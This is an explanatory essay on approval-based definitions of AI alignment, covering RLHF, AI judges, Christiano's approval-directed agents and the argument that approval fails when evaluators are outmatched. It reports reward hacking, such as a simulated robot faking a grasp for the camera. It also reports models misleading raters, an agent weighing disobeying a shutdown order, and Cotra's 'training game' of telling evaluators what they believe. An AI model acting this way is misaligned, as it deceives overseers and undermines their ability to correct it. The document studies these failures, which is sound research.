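# Approval-based definitions of AI alignment and how they fail when evaluators are outmatched

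## Alignment, overseers and training on ratings

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want them to do. Even a very capable system can pursue something other than what its makers or users had in mind. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. A model can do this well without following instructions, telling the truth or refusing dangerous requests. For that reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the prediction objective as misaligned.

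Developers need a definition of alignment to know what to train for and whether they have succeeded, but existing definitions leave much open. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined alignment in terms of motive, so that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano gives the example of a human assistant who buys apples, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano called this definition "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what counts as a motive in a machine, and even less clear what "what the operator wants" refers to.

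Nobody can observe intentions directly, so in practice developers measure something else. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to follow user intentions, which they spelled out as being helpful, honest and harmless. Their main metric was how often hired raters preferred one model's answers to another's. The raters had not written most of the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could therefore misjudge what the user wanted.

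The *overseer* is the person, group or system whose approval a definition treats as the standard of alignment. The *evaluator* is whoever rates the outputs, often a hurried stand-in for the overseer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called its rater a "human overseer", but most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task and typically spent three to five seconds on a judgement.

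### How training on ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most useful tasks have no score, so RLHF builds one from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games, and Ouyang and colleagues later applied it to a language model answering many kinds of requests. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs.

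Before the training on ratings, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The *reward model* is a separate neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. Training adjusts the network until its numbers predict the contractors' choices.
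3. **Adjust the policy.** The policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score highly. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

A simple formula links the scores in the second step to choices. If A and B are two answers to the same prompt, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

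P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices most probable.

Raters disagree and make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Random mistakes largely cancel out with enough comparisons, but consistent ones do not. If evaluators regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference too.

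The third step needs a brake, because the reward model is dependable only on answers similar to those it learned from. A policy under strong pressure to raise its score may drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

training score = r(answer) − β log(p(answer) / q(answer)).

Here *p* is the probability the current policy assigns to the answer, *q* is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The further the policy moves from the starting model, the more reward its answers need to offset the penalty. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model.

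*Direct preference optimization* adjusts the policy from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives it as the leading example of a one-stage method. The training signal still comes from somebody's preferences. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward passing the check instead of approval. Approval matters most on tasks that have no such check.

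### AI models as evaluators

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and AI models, called *judges*, now do much of the rating. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one dollar and more than ten, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert also says that AI feedback eventually became the default.

The earliest known large-scale version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as "answers should be truthful". A judge receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that better fits those principles. Training works as in RLHF, except that the judge's choices replace the contractors'.

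A more recent approach gives the judge a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some rubric items are strict (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are softer (engaging language). The judge marks the answer against each item, and the combined mark becomes the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run of this type that used 402 prompts, split between training and validation, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. A Google Gemini model did the judging, at a total cost of about $12 for 50 training steps.

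*Rubricon* (2026) goes further and automates the writing of the rubrics. Its training run used 1,204 health prompts, and the same Gemini model scored the answers in training and in the final test. The test used criteria written by experts, but if the model tended to accept a certain type of bad answer, this could have affected both sets of scores, and the test would have been a poor way to detect it.

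According to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some later research favours sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to models. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human ratings are noisier but less biased than AI ratings. If that is right, moving to AI judges reduces the random errors that cancel out across many ratings, but may add systematic errors that remain however many ratings are collected.

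### Good work, careful approval and hurried approval

Suppose a client hires a contractor to rewire a flat. The client wants wiring that will carry the load for years without shocking anyone or starting a fire. Whether the wiring will do this doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

A careful electrician could spend a day in the flat, opening junction boxes and testing each circuit. Her verdict would be good evidence about the wiring, though she could still miss a nick in a cable behind the plaster. The client has ten minutes, so he checks that the lights come on and the sockets are straight, then signs off on the work.

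How good the work is, how a careful expert would judge it, and how a hurried evaluator does judge it are three separate quantities. RLHF adds a fourth, the reward model's score, which predicts the hurried evaluator's judgment, and the policy learns to raise that score.

Suppose the client owns a hundred flats and the electrician keeps a private record of which ones have faults. When we check the client's inspections, we treat her record as the *ground truth*, meaning the correct verdict on each flat. The client cannot see this record. Suppose his inspections give the following results.

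| | Client accepts | Client rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wiring | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Faulty wiring | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The 15 faulty flats that the client accepts are *false positives*. The eight sound flats that he rejects, perhaps because he dislikes a visible cable, are *false negatives*. The false positive rate is the share of faulty flats that he accepts, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false negative rate is the share of sound flats that he rejects, eight out of 80, or 10%. He accepts most of the faulty flats even though his overall error rate is only 23%, or 23 flats out of 100.

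Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use nearly the same measures: how often a model's output is correct, how often people approve it, how often they misjudge it, and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The ground truth for the answers came from several readers without a time limit, and for the programs from an average of 34 tests each. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug, and careful readers can be wrong too. The experiment therefore measures hurried judgments against more careful checks, and cannot measure the errors in those checks.

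The table also shows how approval can rise while the work stays the same. Suppose the contractor earns a fee for every flat the client accepts. He could repair the 20 faulty flats, or he could straighten the sockets in the five of them that failed inspection and leave the wires alone. If the client then accepts those five, approval rises from 87 flats to 92, the number of sound flats stays at 80, and the false positive rate reaches 100%. Even if no contractor is dishonest, a client who rehires whichever contractors pass the most inspections will end up with ones who are good at passing inspections.

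Researchers call the corresponding behaviour in AI systems *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most such measures are proxies, with user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object and evaluators judged it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, but the fix depended on somebody noticing the trick.

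Wen and colleagues distinguish policies that exploit flaws found only in the reward model from policies that exploit weaknesses in human judgement. A policy of the first kind might produce barely readable text that scores highly, but people who see the text can reject it. The second kind is more dangerous because it misleads the people who might otherwise have rejected its output.

### The appeal of approval

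Despite these weaknesses, approval is appealing, largely because people often recognise good work that they could not have specified in advance. In the same 2017 project, OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In less than an hour, an evaluator compared about 900 pairs of short clips, choosing the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly. The formula worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

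Approval also lets people ask for more than they can do themselves. A system that learns only by imitating people has trouble going far beyond them, whereas an evaluator may recognise a better performance than he could give. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed in their research programme that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that checking a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question, but thought the assumption would hold again if the system had to explain its answer.

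The wiring example suggests that how far we can rely on this assumption depends on which outcomes an evaluator can see. The client can check whether the lights come on far more easily than he could install them. It is harder for him to judge whether the flat will be safe in ten years, which matters more to him.

Training on approval is also practical because developers can use whatever preferences people supply, without first settling what is good. Leike and colleagues presented this neutrality as a feature of their approach and set aside the question of whose preferences to use. Any particular system is still trained on somebody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to broader human values.

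### Definition and training signal

Whether approval is a good definition of alignment is a separate question from whether it is a good training signal, though the two are easy to confuse. Under the definition, being aligned means doing what an overseer approves of, or would approve of under better conditions. Approval is a good training signal if rewarding it produces systems that do good work.

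Approval can serve as a definition of alignment or as a training signal, and it may suit one role but not the other. A client's signature may be a sensible basis for paying a contractor, even though it doesn't make the wiring safe. A definition based on the verdict of an ideally careful inspector might be correct but of little use in training, because no such inspector is available to check thousands of outputs a day. An argument or experiment that counts against approval in one role may therefore not count against it in the other. Some proposals combine the two roles, including the approval-directed agent, which would choose each action by predicting how highly its overseer would rate it.

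## Definitions that make approval the standard

Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in *Approval directed agents* (2014), some years before anyone trained large language models on human ratings. At the time, most writers on AI safety assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals, and they asked how to choose acceptable ones. Christiano asked whether a system could instead have no goal of its own and choose each action according to an overseer's opinion of it.

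### The approval-directed agent

The essay has two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. When Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, Arthur picks the action *a* that maximises

V(a) = E[rating Hugh would give *a* after long consideration].

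E stands for expected value, the average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by the probability Arthur assigns to each. Arthur acts on its predictions of these ratings, and Hugh does not normally give any.

A goal-directed agent picks the action that maximises

E[U(outcome) | *a*],

where U is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. This agent works out where each action will lead and scores the result itself. Consequences matter to Arthur too, but only through Hugh, who will presumably give a low rating to an action that he expects to end badly.

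Suppose each agent manages a block of flats and has to reduce electricity use. If U counts only kilowatt-hours, the goal-directed agent does best by cutting off the power. Arthur considers what Hugh would think of that action. Christiano compared the two designs again in *Abstract approval-direction*, using the case of an agent that has been firmly told to shut down but calculates that it could serve its user better by staying on. An agent with the goal of serving the user then has a reason to disobey. An agent that maximises V shuts down if the user would rate shutting down more highly, and the user can make exceptions for emergencies.

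Christiano thought the simplest way to build Arthur would be to start from a machine that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, the designer would ask the machine what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Today's AI judges answer roughly this kind of question, though they are usually asked to rate the quality of an answer rather than predict what a particular person would conclude after hours of thought.

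Christiano later used the name *act-based agents* for a family that includes approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that follow the user's preferences about the next step. All of them act on what the user wants done now and leave the user to think about the distant future.

### The lesser of two abilities

If Arthur's predictions are good, its actions get higher ratings than any other procedure could achieve, but they are not always the best actions. Christiano's example is chess. Suppose the best move is a queen sacrifice that wins fifteen moves later. If Hugh would still call it a blunder after studying the position, Arthur predicts a low rating and plays something else, even if it has seen the win. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so whichever of them is less capable limits the quality of its decisions.

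Arthur is still useful to Hugh, partly because he saves Hugh work. Hugh's ratings are only imaginary, so he can oversee many agents at once and spend his real time elsewhere. The imaginary Hugh can also think for hours about a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, and Christiano allowed this Hugh computers, assistants and hindsight. These additions raise the limit by improving Hugh, and they make the definition depend on an overseer who may not exist.

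Christiano's other answer is to have Hugh judge smaller decisions. A chess program uses much of its computation to decide which lines of play to examine, and Hugh could rate those choices instead of the final move. He may not see that a sacrifice wins, but he can agree that it is worth examining, that the obvious recapture comes next, and that the resulting position deserves more time. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh would endorse each of them, the whole system could play much better than Hugh does.

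Chess is an easier case because the game eventually shows who was right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because he does not understand it. If he always rejects such designs, he permanently gives up many things the system could do.

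### How the overseer should rate

Even a well-informed overseer can get bad results by using the rating scale carelessly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to every other action. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99, and taking a longer road has an expected rating of 0.01. Arthur crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save some time.

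Hugh could avoid this by judging the decision on what Arthur knew, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, 0.995 for a detour that turns out to be unnecessary and 1 for a detour that avoids a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now slightly above 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

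Hugh knows the right answer in this example and reports it truthfully, and Arthur predicts him well. The fault lies entirely in how Hugh converts his opinion into a number. Pairwise comparisons in RLHF can have a similar fault, since a contractor who only picks answer A over answer B doesn't record whether B was slightly worse or dangerous. An approval-based definition has to specify how the overseer rates as well as who the overseer is.

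### Three choices in an approval-based definition

Approval-based definitions differ in what the overseer approves of, whether the approval is actual or predicted, and whether it comes before or after the consequences are known.

The overseer might approve of a single action, a plan, an outcome or the reasoning behind a decision. Outcomes are the hardest to judge because, as *Abstract approval-direction* points out, judging a whole future could mean evaluating billions of years of history and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Actions are easier. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is the better bet, given the evidence the system has and the time it has to think. If he has seen at least as much and thought for at least as long, a system that predicts his verdict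 will do as well as one that predicts the diamond's location. The argument no longer holds when the system knows things that the overseer does not.

Actual approval comes from someone who has looked at the work. Predicted approval is a forecast that can be wrong and may concern conditions that never occur, such as Hugh's long afternoon of thought. The two are often combined. *In defense of maximization*, another of Christiano's essays, describes a system whose overseer reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions before it carries them out. The system chooses every action to get the best rating if the overseer reviews it.

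An overseer who waits for the results before judging an action can learn from them, but some results are irreversible and others may affect his judgement. Deciding in advance avoids both problems, but he then has to rely on foresight. Google DeepMind later built a training method, MONA, around approval in advance.

| Scheme | What the overseer approves of | Actual or predicted | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
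| Christiano's Arthur | An action | Predicted, after long imagined thought | Before the action |
| Agent that seeks future approval | An outcome, including the overseer's own state of mind | The agent predicts actual approval in the future | After the consequences |
| RLHF for a chatbot | An answer | A reward model predicts quick ratings, having learned from actual ones | Before anyone acts on the answer |
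| RLHF for a simulated robot | A short clip of behaviour | As for a chatbot | After the results visible in the clip |

RLHF for chatbots rates much the same things as Christiano's proposal, at much the same point, but with less thought behind the ratings. Its reward model predicts what a contractor would choose under ordinary working conditions, rather than what Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's proposal, would conclude after hours of study.

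RLHF is also a method of training, whereas Arthur's rule is a way of making decisions. A policy trained by RLHF may or may not choose actions by predicting what an overseer would approve of. Christiano raised this difficulty in 2014. He doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through candidate systems and keeping the highest-rated ones, because high ratings in tests would not guarantee that a system sought approval in general. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they do not reliably pursue it. Christiano later changed his mind and thought that such a search, including the gradient descent that developers use to train neural networks, probably could produce an approval-directed agent.

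### Fewer decisions to get right in advance

Christiano favors approval largely because it requires designers to settle so little beforehand. A goal-directed agent given the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, because a correction looks like a loss by the standard of its current goal. Mistakes in its starting beliefs, its theory of rational choice or the way it handles infinite quantities can persist for the same reason. Arthur has no such commitments. If Hugh comes to think that Arthur reasons badly, he would give a high rating to repairing the reasoning and to appointing a better overseer.

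The drawback is that Arthur is only as stable as Hugh. Christiano acknowledged that approval-directed systems depend on their overseers in this way, but he counted it as an advantage, since Hugh's knowledge can improve while his values stay the same. But if someone talks Hugh into a harmful change, Arthur's rule includes no safeguard against it.

Christiano also hoped that agent and overseer could grow stronger together. Developers would begin with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer. The agent would advise the overseer or help define a better one, and the improved overseer would then judge a more capable agent. At each stage the overseer has to approve the next step and recognise whether it is a real improvement. Recognising a real improvement is much harder than giving approval, and an overseer who cannot tell a wiser adviser from a more persuasive one may choose the persuasive one.

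### Graceful failure and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully when their designers make mistakes. According to *Approval directed agents*, if Hugh is apathetic and gives each action only a superficial look, the result would be a half-hearted agent, not one that aggressively pursues a distorted version of his values. People would soon notice the problem, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid it.

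The word "deliberately" makes the exception look narrower than it is. Evaluators watching OpenAI's simulated robot unintentionally rewarded it when its hand only appeared to grasp an object. Superficial ratings produce half-hearted work only if the agent makes no effort to meet the superficial standard.

Christiano later extended the claim to all act-based agents. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of it killing them. He pictured the good-enough interpretations of a user's preferences as a large crater, with the correct interpretation at its centre. An agent anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, and its remaining errors would get corrected over time.

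Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this optimism. In Christiano's restatement of the objection, a predictor of human approval might learn from its examples that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but learn a notion of utility slightly different from theirs. In some new situation, the action that maximises this learned utility could kill the users, and the predictor would still forecast their approval.

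Christiano was unpersuaded, because any person can see that this would be an absurdly bad prediction. He thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that the error might look so obvious only because we are humans predicting other humans. Another participant in the exchange thought the answer depended on which actions the agent considers. Small errors about what people want may be harmless if the agent chooses among things people ordinarily do, but if it searches a vast range of actions for the highest predicted rating, it can find the rare places where the prediction is badly wrong.

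In a related discussion, Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle the disagreement in time. A simple system might pass every available test, and appear to have learned what people approve of, because the test problems resembled its training problems. The first real test of the idea might then come with a system powerful enough to make failure irreversible.

### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

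Christiano himself described the danger in choosing the most approved action. He wrote in *In defense of maximization* that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The overseer might give the highest rating to a proposal because he misunderstands it and expects impossibly good results. The proposal might also come with an argument that exploits human weaknesses, or contain something that takes over his computer when he opens it. An agent that maximises approval actively searches for these failures, however likely they are.

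He still thought the concern was probably not fatal. Because the overseer rates actions, the agent gains nothing by changing the whole world into some strange state the overseer would approve of. It gains only from misleading or attacking the overseer during a review. The overseer can also use other AI systems. Slightly weaker ones could check the review process beforehand, and equally strong ones could object to a proposal or argue for a rival one.

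How much protection comes from rating actions depends on what counts as an action. IssaRice raises this point in the wiki page *Possibility of act-based agents*, when discussing Christiano's claim that a chain of individually approved steps is unlikely to end in manipulation. An AI has little room for deceit when it moves a robot's arm by a centimetre, but a great deal when it submits a long written proposal. Every answer a chatbot gives is also writing addressed to the person who judges it.

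Some critics think that no amount of checking can fix the basic design, because an agent that aims at high evaluations has a reason to study the evaluator's blind spots, and an agent that cares about the thing being evaluated does not. As contractors become more skilled, one who wants the client's signature gets better at obtaining signatures, while one who wants safe wiring and uses the client's comments to find what to fix gets better at wiring. Defenders of approval reply that the second contractor also relies on an internal judgement of what is safe, which a bad plan can fool too. They add that nobody knows how to train an AI system to care about the thing being evaluated. Any account of how to do so would need to explain why training did not produce an agent with a similar but mistaken concern.

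Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, offers a partial defence. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposed way of training such agents, which Byrnes doubts would work well.) Byrnes uses Abram Demski's 2018 distinction between agents that try to maximise their overseer's future approval and agents that judge their plans by the overseer's present opinion. The first kind has a reason to brainwash the overseer, who would then approve. The second kind gives that plan a low score because the overseer objects to it now.

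Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest and would enjoy the praise, but when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which pushes him away from the plan. Byrnes grants that other motives may outweigh this push. People do sometimes behave this way, so the arrangement is at least compatible with general intelligence.

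Two problems remain in Byrnes's account. No person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a working system would consider, so the system needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may judge plans differently from the real person. The substitute also has to judge ideas that the overseer has never encountered. If the system is inventing new technology, the overseer may have no idea what a plan means. Judging plans by the overseer's present opinion removes the incentive to corrupt him later, but it doesn't protect against a plan that he misunderstands now. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution.

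### Approving of the reasoning

Christiano's most fundamental remedy was to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well. Suppose Arthur could search for the argument most likely to persuade Hugh, whether or not it is true. That search is itself an internal step, and Hugh would not approve of it. If Arthur takes only the internal steps that Hugh would approve of, it never begins the search, so it doesn't find the misleading argument.

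*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to design such an agent's internal decisions. The designers could choose each internal step to raise V(a), the rating of the final action. Searching for a misleading argument would then be a good step, because it leads to a higher rating. Or they could give each internal decision *i* its own score, Vᵢ, which reflects what the overseer would think of that step. The search would then score badly, even if the argument it found would earn a high rating. Christiano preferred separate scores, though he did not think the other arrangement was clearly dangerous.

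Not every step Arthur takes can have its own approval score, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps. If each of those also needed approval, Arthur would never get started. At some level the machine just follows its program. Christiano expected the process to end in routines weaker than the overseer, and he expected any tricks by those routines to be a smaller and more familiar problem.

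Applying the idea to a neural network is harder because the internal steps are operations on large arrays of numbers, and Hugh would have no opinion about most of them. Developers train these networks with *backpropagation*, an algorithm that calculates how each part of the network affected the final score. Christiano noted that backpropagation could count as a crude way to score each step separately. But if it is too crude, the steps in effect serve only to raise V(a). In RLHF, the training signal usually rewards an internal step for its contribution to the final rating, whether or not anyone would approve of the step.

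The definition also has a drawback. Christiano accepted that an agent made of approved steps might reach decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he welcomed this as a way past the limit on ability. But Hugh then approves only the small steps that lead to the decision. If he slightly misjudges many of them, the errors may add up to a decision he would have rejected had he understood it. Christiano considered internal approval-direction the most important question for follow-up work. He guessed that whether anyone could build a capable agent without goal-directed parts would depend on how AI developed.

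### Approval and intent

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, which he repeated in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, depends on what a system is trying to do and does not mention approval. Under this definition, an aligned system can still overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake. Leike and colleagues' definition concerns behaviour. They wanted agents to understand the user's intentions partly so that the agents would avoid solutions such as exploiting a simulator bug, which can satisfy the stated task without giving the user what he wanted.

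An AI system manages repairs for the client who wants safe wiring, and it finds a damaged cable behind his kitchen wall. It is trying to do what he wants, so it recommends opening the wall. He does not believe the cable is damaged, resents the expense and gives the recommendation a low rating. The system is aligned by Christiano's 2018 definition but fails by the standard of the client's actual approval. If he would have changed his mind after a day with a good electrician, the recommendation meets the standard of approval after long consideration, which then agrees with Christiano's definition in this case.

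Another system has no concern for the client's safety. It straightens the sockets, reports that all is well and gets a high rating. It has behaved as an aligned system should if the standard is actual approval. It fails the other two definitions, because it is not trying to give him safe wiring and its behaviour does not carry out his intentions.

The definitions also differ on honest mistakes. If Arthur throws Hugh a surprise party, wrongly predicting that he would like it, Hugh does not approve of the action, yet Arthur may have been trying to please him. The error is a failure under a definition by approval, at least in that instance, but not under a definition by intent.

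When a client can check a job thoroughly, a system that wants to help him and one that only wants his approval may earn identical ratings. They behave differently on the parts he doesn't check, such as the work behind the plaster.

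## The argument that approval fails when the evaluator is outmatched

An *outmatched evaluator* cannot reliably tell a system's good outputs from bad ones that look good. Whether an evaluator is outmatched depends on the system as well as the evaluator. A client who has had his flat rewired can judge a careless handyman well enough, because careless work shows, but he will have more trouble with a contractor who has learned exactly what clients look at. Similarly, an evaluator may be able to judge this year's system but not next year's, so a training method can stop working even though nobody has changed it.

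The argument that this will happen has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Evaluators make systematic errors. They regularly approve certain kinds of bad output.
2. Training makes a policy more likely to produce whatever evaluators approve, including what they approve by mistake.
3. A more capable system can find more of the outputs that exploit these errors.
4. So if systems become more capable and evaluators do not, the outputs that evaluators approve will increasingly include bad ones.

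A small example is the simulated robot OpenAI trained in 2017, whose hand only appeared to grasp an object when seen from the evaluators' camera. More ratings would not have averaged out the evaluators' error, because anyone watching from that camera was liable to make it. Training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, and this robot had enough control to hold its hand in the right spot. A robot that could only flail would have had little chance of doing so.

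### How far each premise is empirical

Whether evaluators make systematic errors is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. Bad work gets through only when an evaluator wrongly approves it, so the argument is weak when an evaluator mostly errs by rejecting sound work.

The premise about training is partly true by construction, since the algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well. But training can only reward outputs that the policy happens to produce, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much the policy changes. Whether a bad habit spreads, and how quickly, again has to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for this, describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied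 training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If that is right, a policy trained on many kinds of task may learn something more general than a collection of separate tricks.

The premise about capability is the most disputed. A more capable system finds more bad outputs that look good, but it also finds more outputs that are actually good. The conclusion follows only if the evaluator prefers the bad outputs often enough.

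Suppose one in every thousand answers a system might give is wrong, but so appealing that the evaluator would rate it above any correct answer. If the system draws ten answers at random and keeps the one the evaluator would rate highest, it has about a 1% chance of keeping one of these wrong answers. The chance is almost 10% with a hundred answers, 63% with a thousand, and nearly 100% with ten thousand. The evaluator's judgment is the same in every case, so the chance rises only because the system searches more widely.

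The example assumes that the appealing wrong answers score higher than every correct one. If the best correct answers score higher instead, searching more widely helps. Mathematical models can define these conditions exactly, but only experiments can show which ones hold for real evaluators.

### Hidden faults and changed minds

An evaluator may approve bad work because they cannot see what is wrong with it. The fault may be hidden behind a plastered wall, in a proof too long to read, or in the effects a plan will have ten years from now. In such cases, the evaluator has normal judgement but too little information.

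An output can also change how the evaluator judges it. Suppose the contractor leaves a note saying that flickering lights are normal in an old building. The client notices the flickering and would have rejected it before reading the note, but now he accepts it.

More time and a circuit tester would help the client find a hidden fault, but they may not help much against the note, and reading it for longer could make things worse. He would do better to ask someone who has not read it.

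Hidden faults and persuasion also cause different problems for defining alignment as approval. If the overseer would withdraw his approval on learning of a fault, a definition based on better-informed approval can still count the work as bad. But if the output has changed what he wants, he may go on approving however much he learns. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a slow version of this, in which AI systems influence the preferences by which people later judge them. For example, years of contact with AI systems might make people more willing to let them act on their own, even if no single output is especially persuasive. Some of this change might also be a reasonable response to experience, so it is hard to say when approval has become unreliable.

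A system can mislead its evaluators without intending to. OpenAI's algorithm started from random behaviour, and the simulated robot did not need to know there was a camera. Some of its movements happened to look like grasping, and training made them more frequent. Persuasive outputs can arise the same way. If evaluators tend to prefer explanations that sound confident, training will make explanations sound more confident, whether or not they are correct. A system that understood its evaluators could look for such outputs deliberately, and would presumably find them faster.

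### Yudkowsky, Cotra and the AI Security Institute

Yudkowsky gave a general form of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the institute he co-founded. He wrote that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a reward model trained to predict their ratings does best if it learns the errors too. Making the reward model more accurate does not solve the problem, because even a perfect predictor would give high scores to the bad outputs that raters overrate. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them.

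His explanation is that a high rating can come from doing good work, from deceiving the raters, or from replacing them with something that gives high ratings, and the recorded number is the same in each case. He also did not expect people to catch the dangerous cases by inspecting outputs in advance. A plan takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. If a system can make plans that people could not, it knows things they don't, and they cannot trace all the results.

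These claims are about very powerful systems, and the most extreme one is about perfect maximisation. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for straying from the starting model and stops far short of perfect maximisation. The essay gives reasons to expect trouble as optimisation gets stronger, but it does not measure how far optimisation has gone in any actual system.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, also from 2022, extended the argument to a model that understands its evaluators. She imagined a company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks until it can do frontier science by itself. By then, she argued, Alex would understand its evaluators at least as well as a literature student understands how a professor's politics affect the marks. Where the evaluators were wrong and Alex knew better,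 it would get a higher rating for telling them what they already believed than for telling them the truth. Cotra's example is the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the earth goes round the sun, it would probably get a better rating by not saying so.

Cotra called this strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregards what people intended whenever that earns more reward. She doubted that more thoughtful evaluators would stop this, because Alex would still have an incentive to exploit whatever they overlooked. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the training included no case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

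Cotra's story explicitly assumes that Magma builds the most powerful models it can and takes only obvious precautions against a takeover. She adopted these assumptions as a starting point for discussion and did not claim that they were true. She also conceded that white lies and flattery in the laboratory would do limited damage. She worried about what the same strategy would lead to once many copies of Alex were at work in the world and people no longer understood what the copies were doing.

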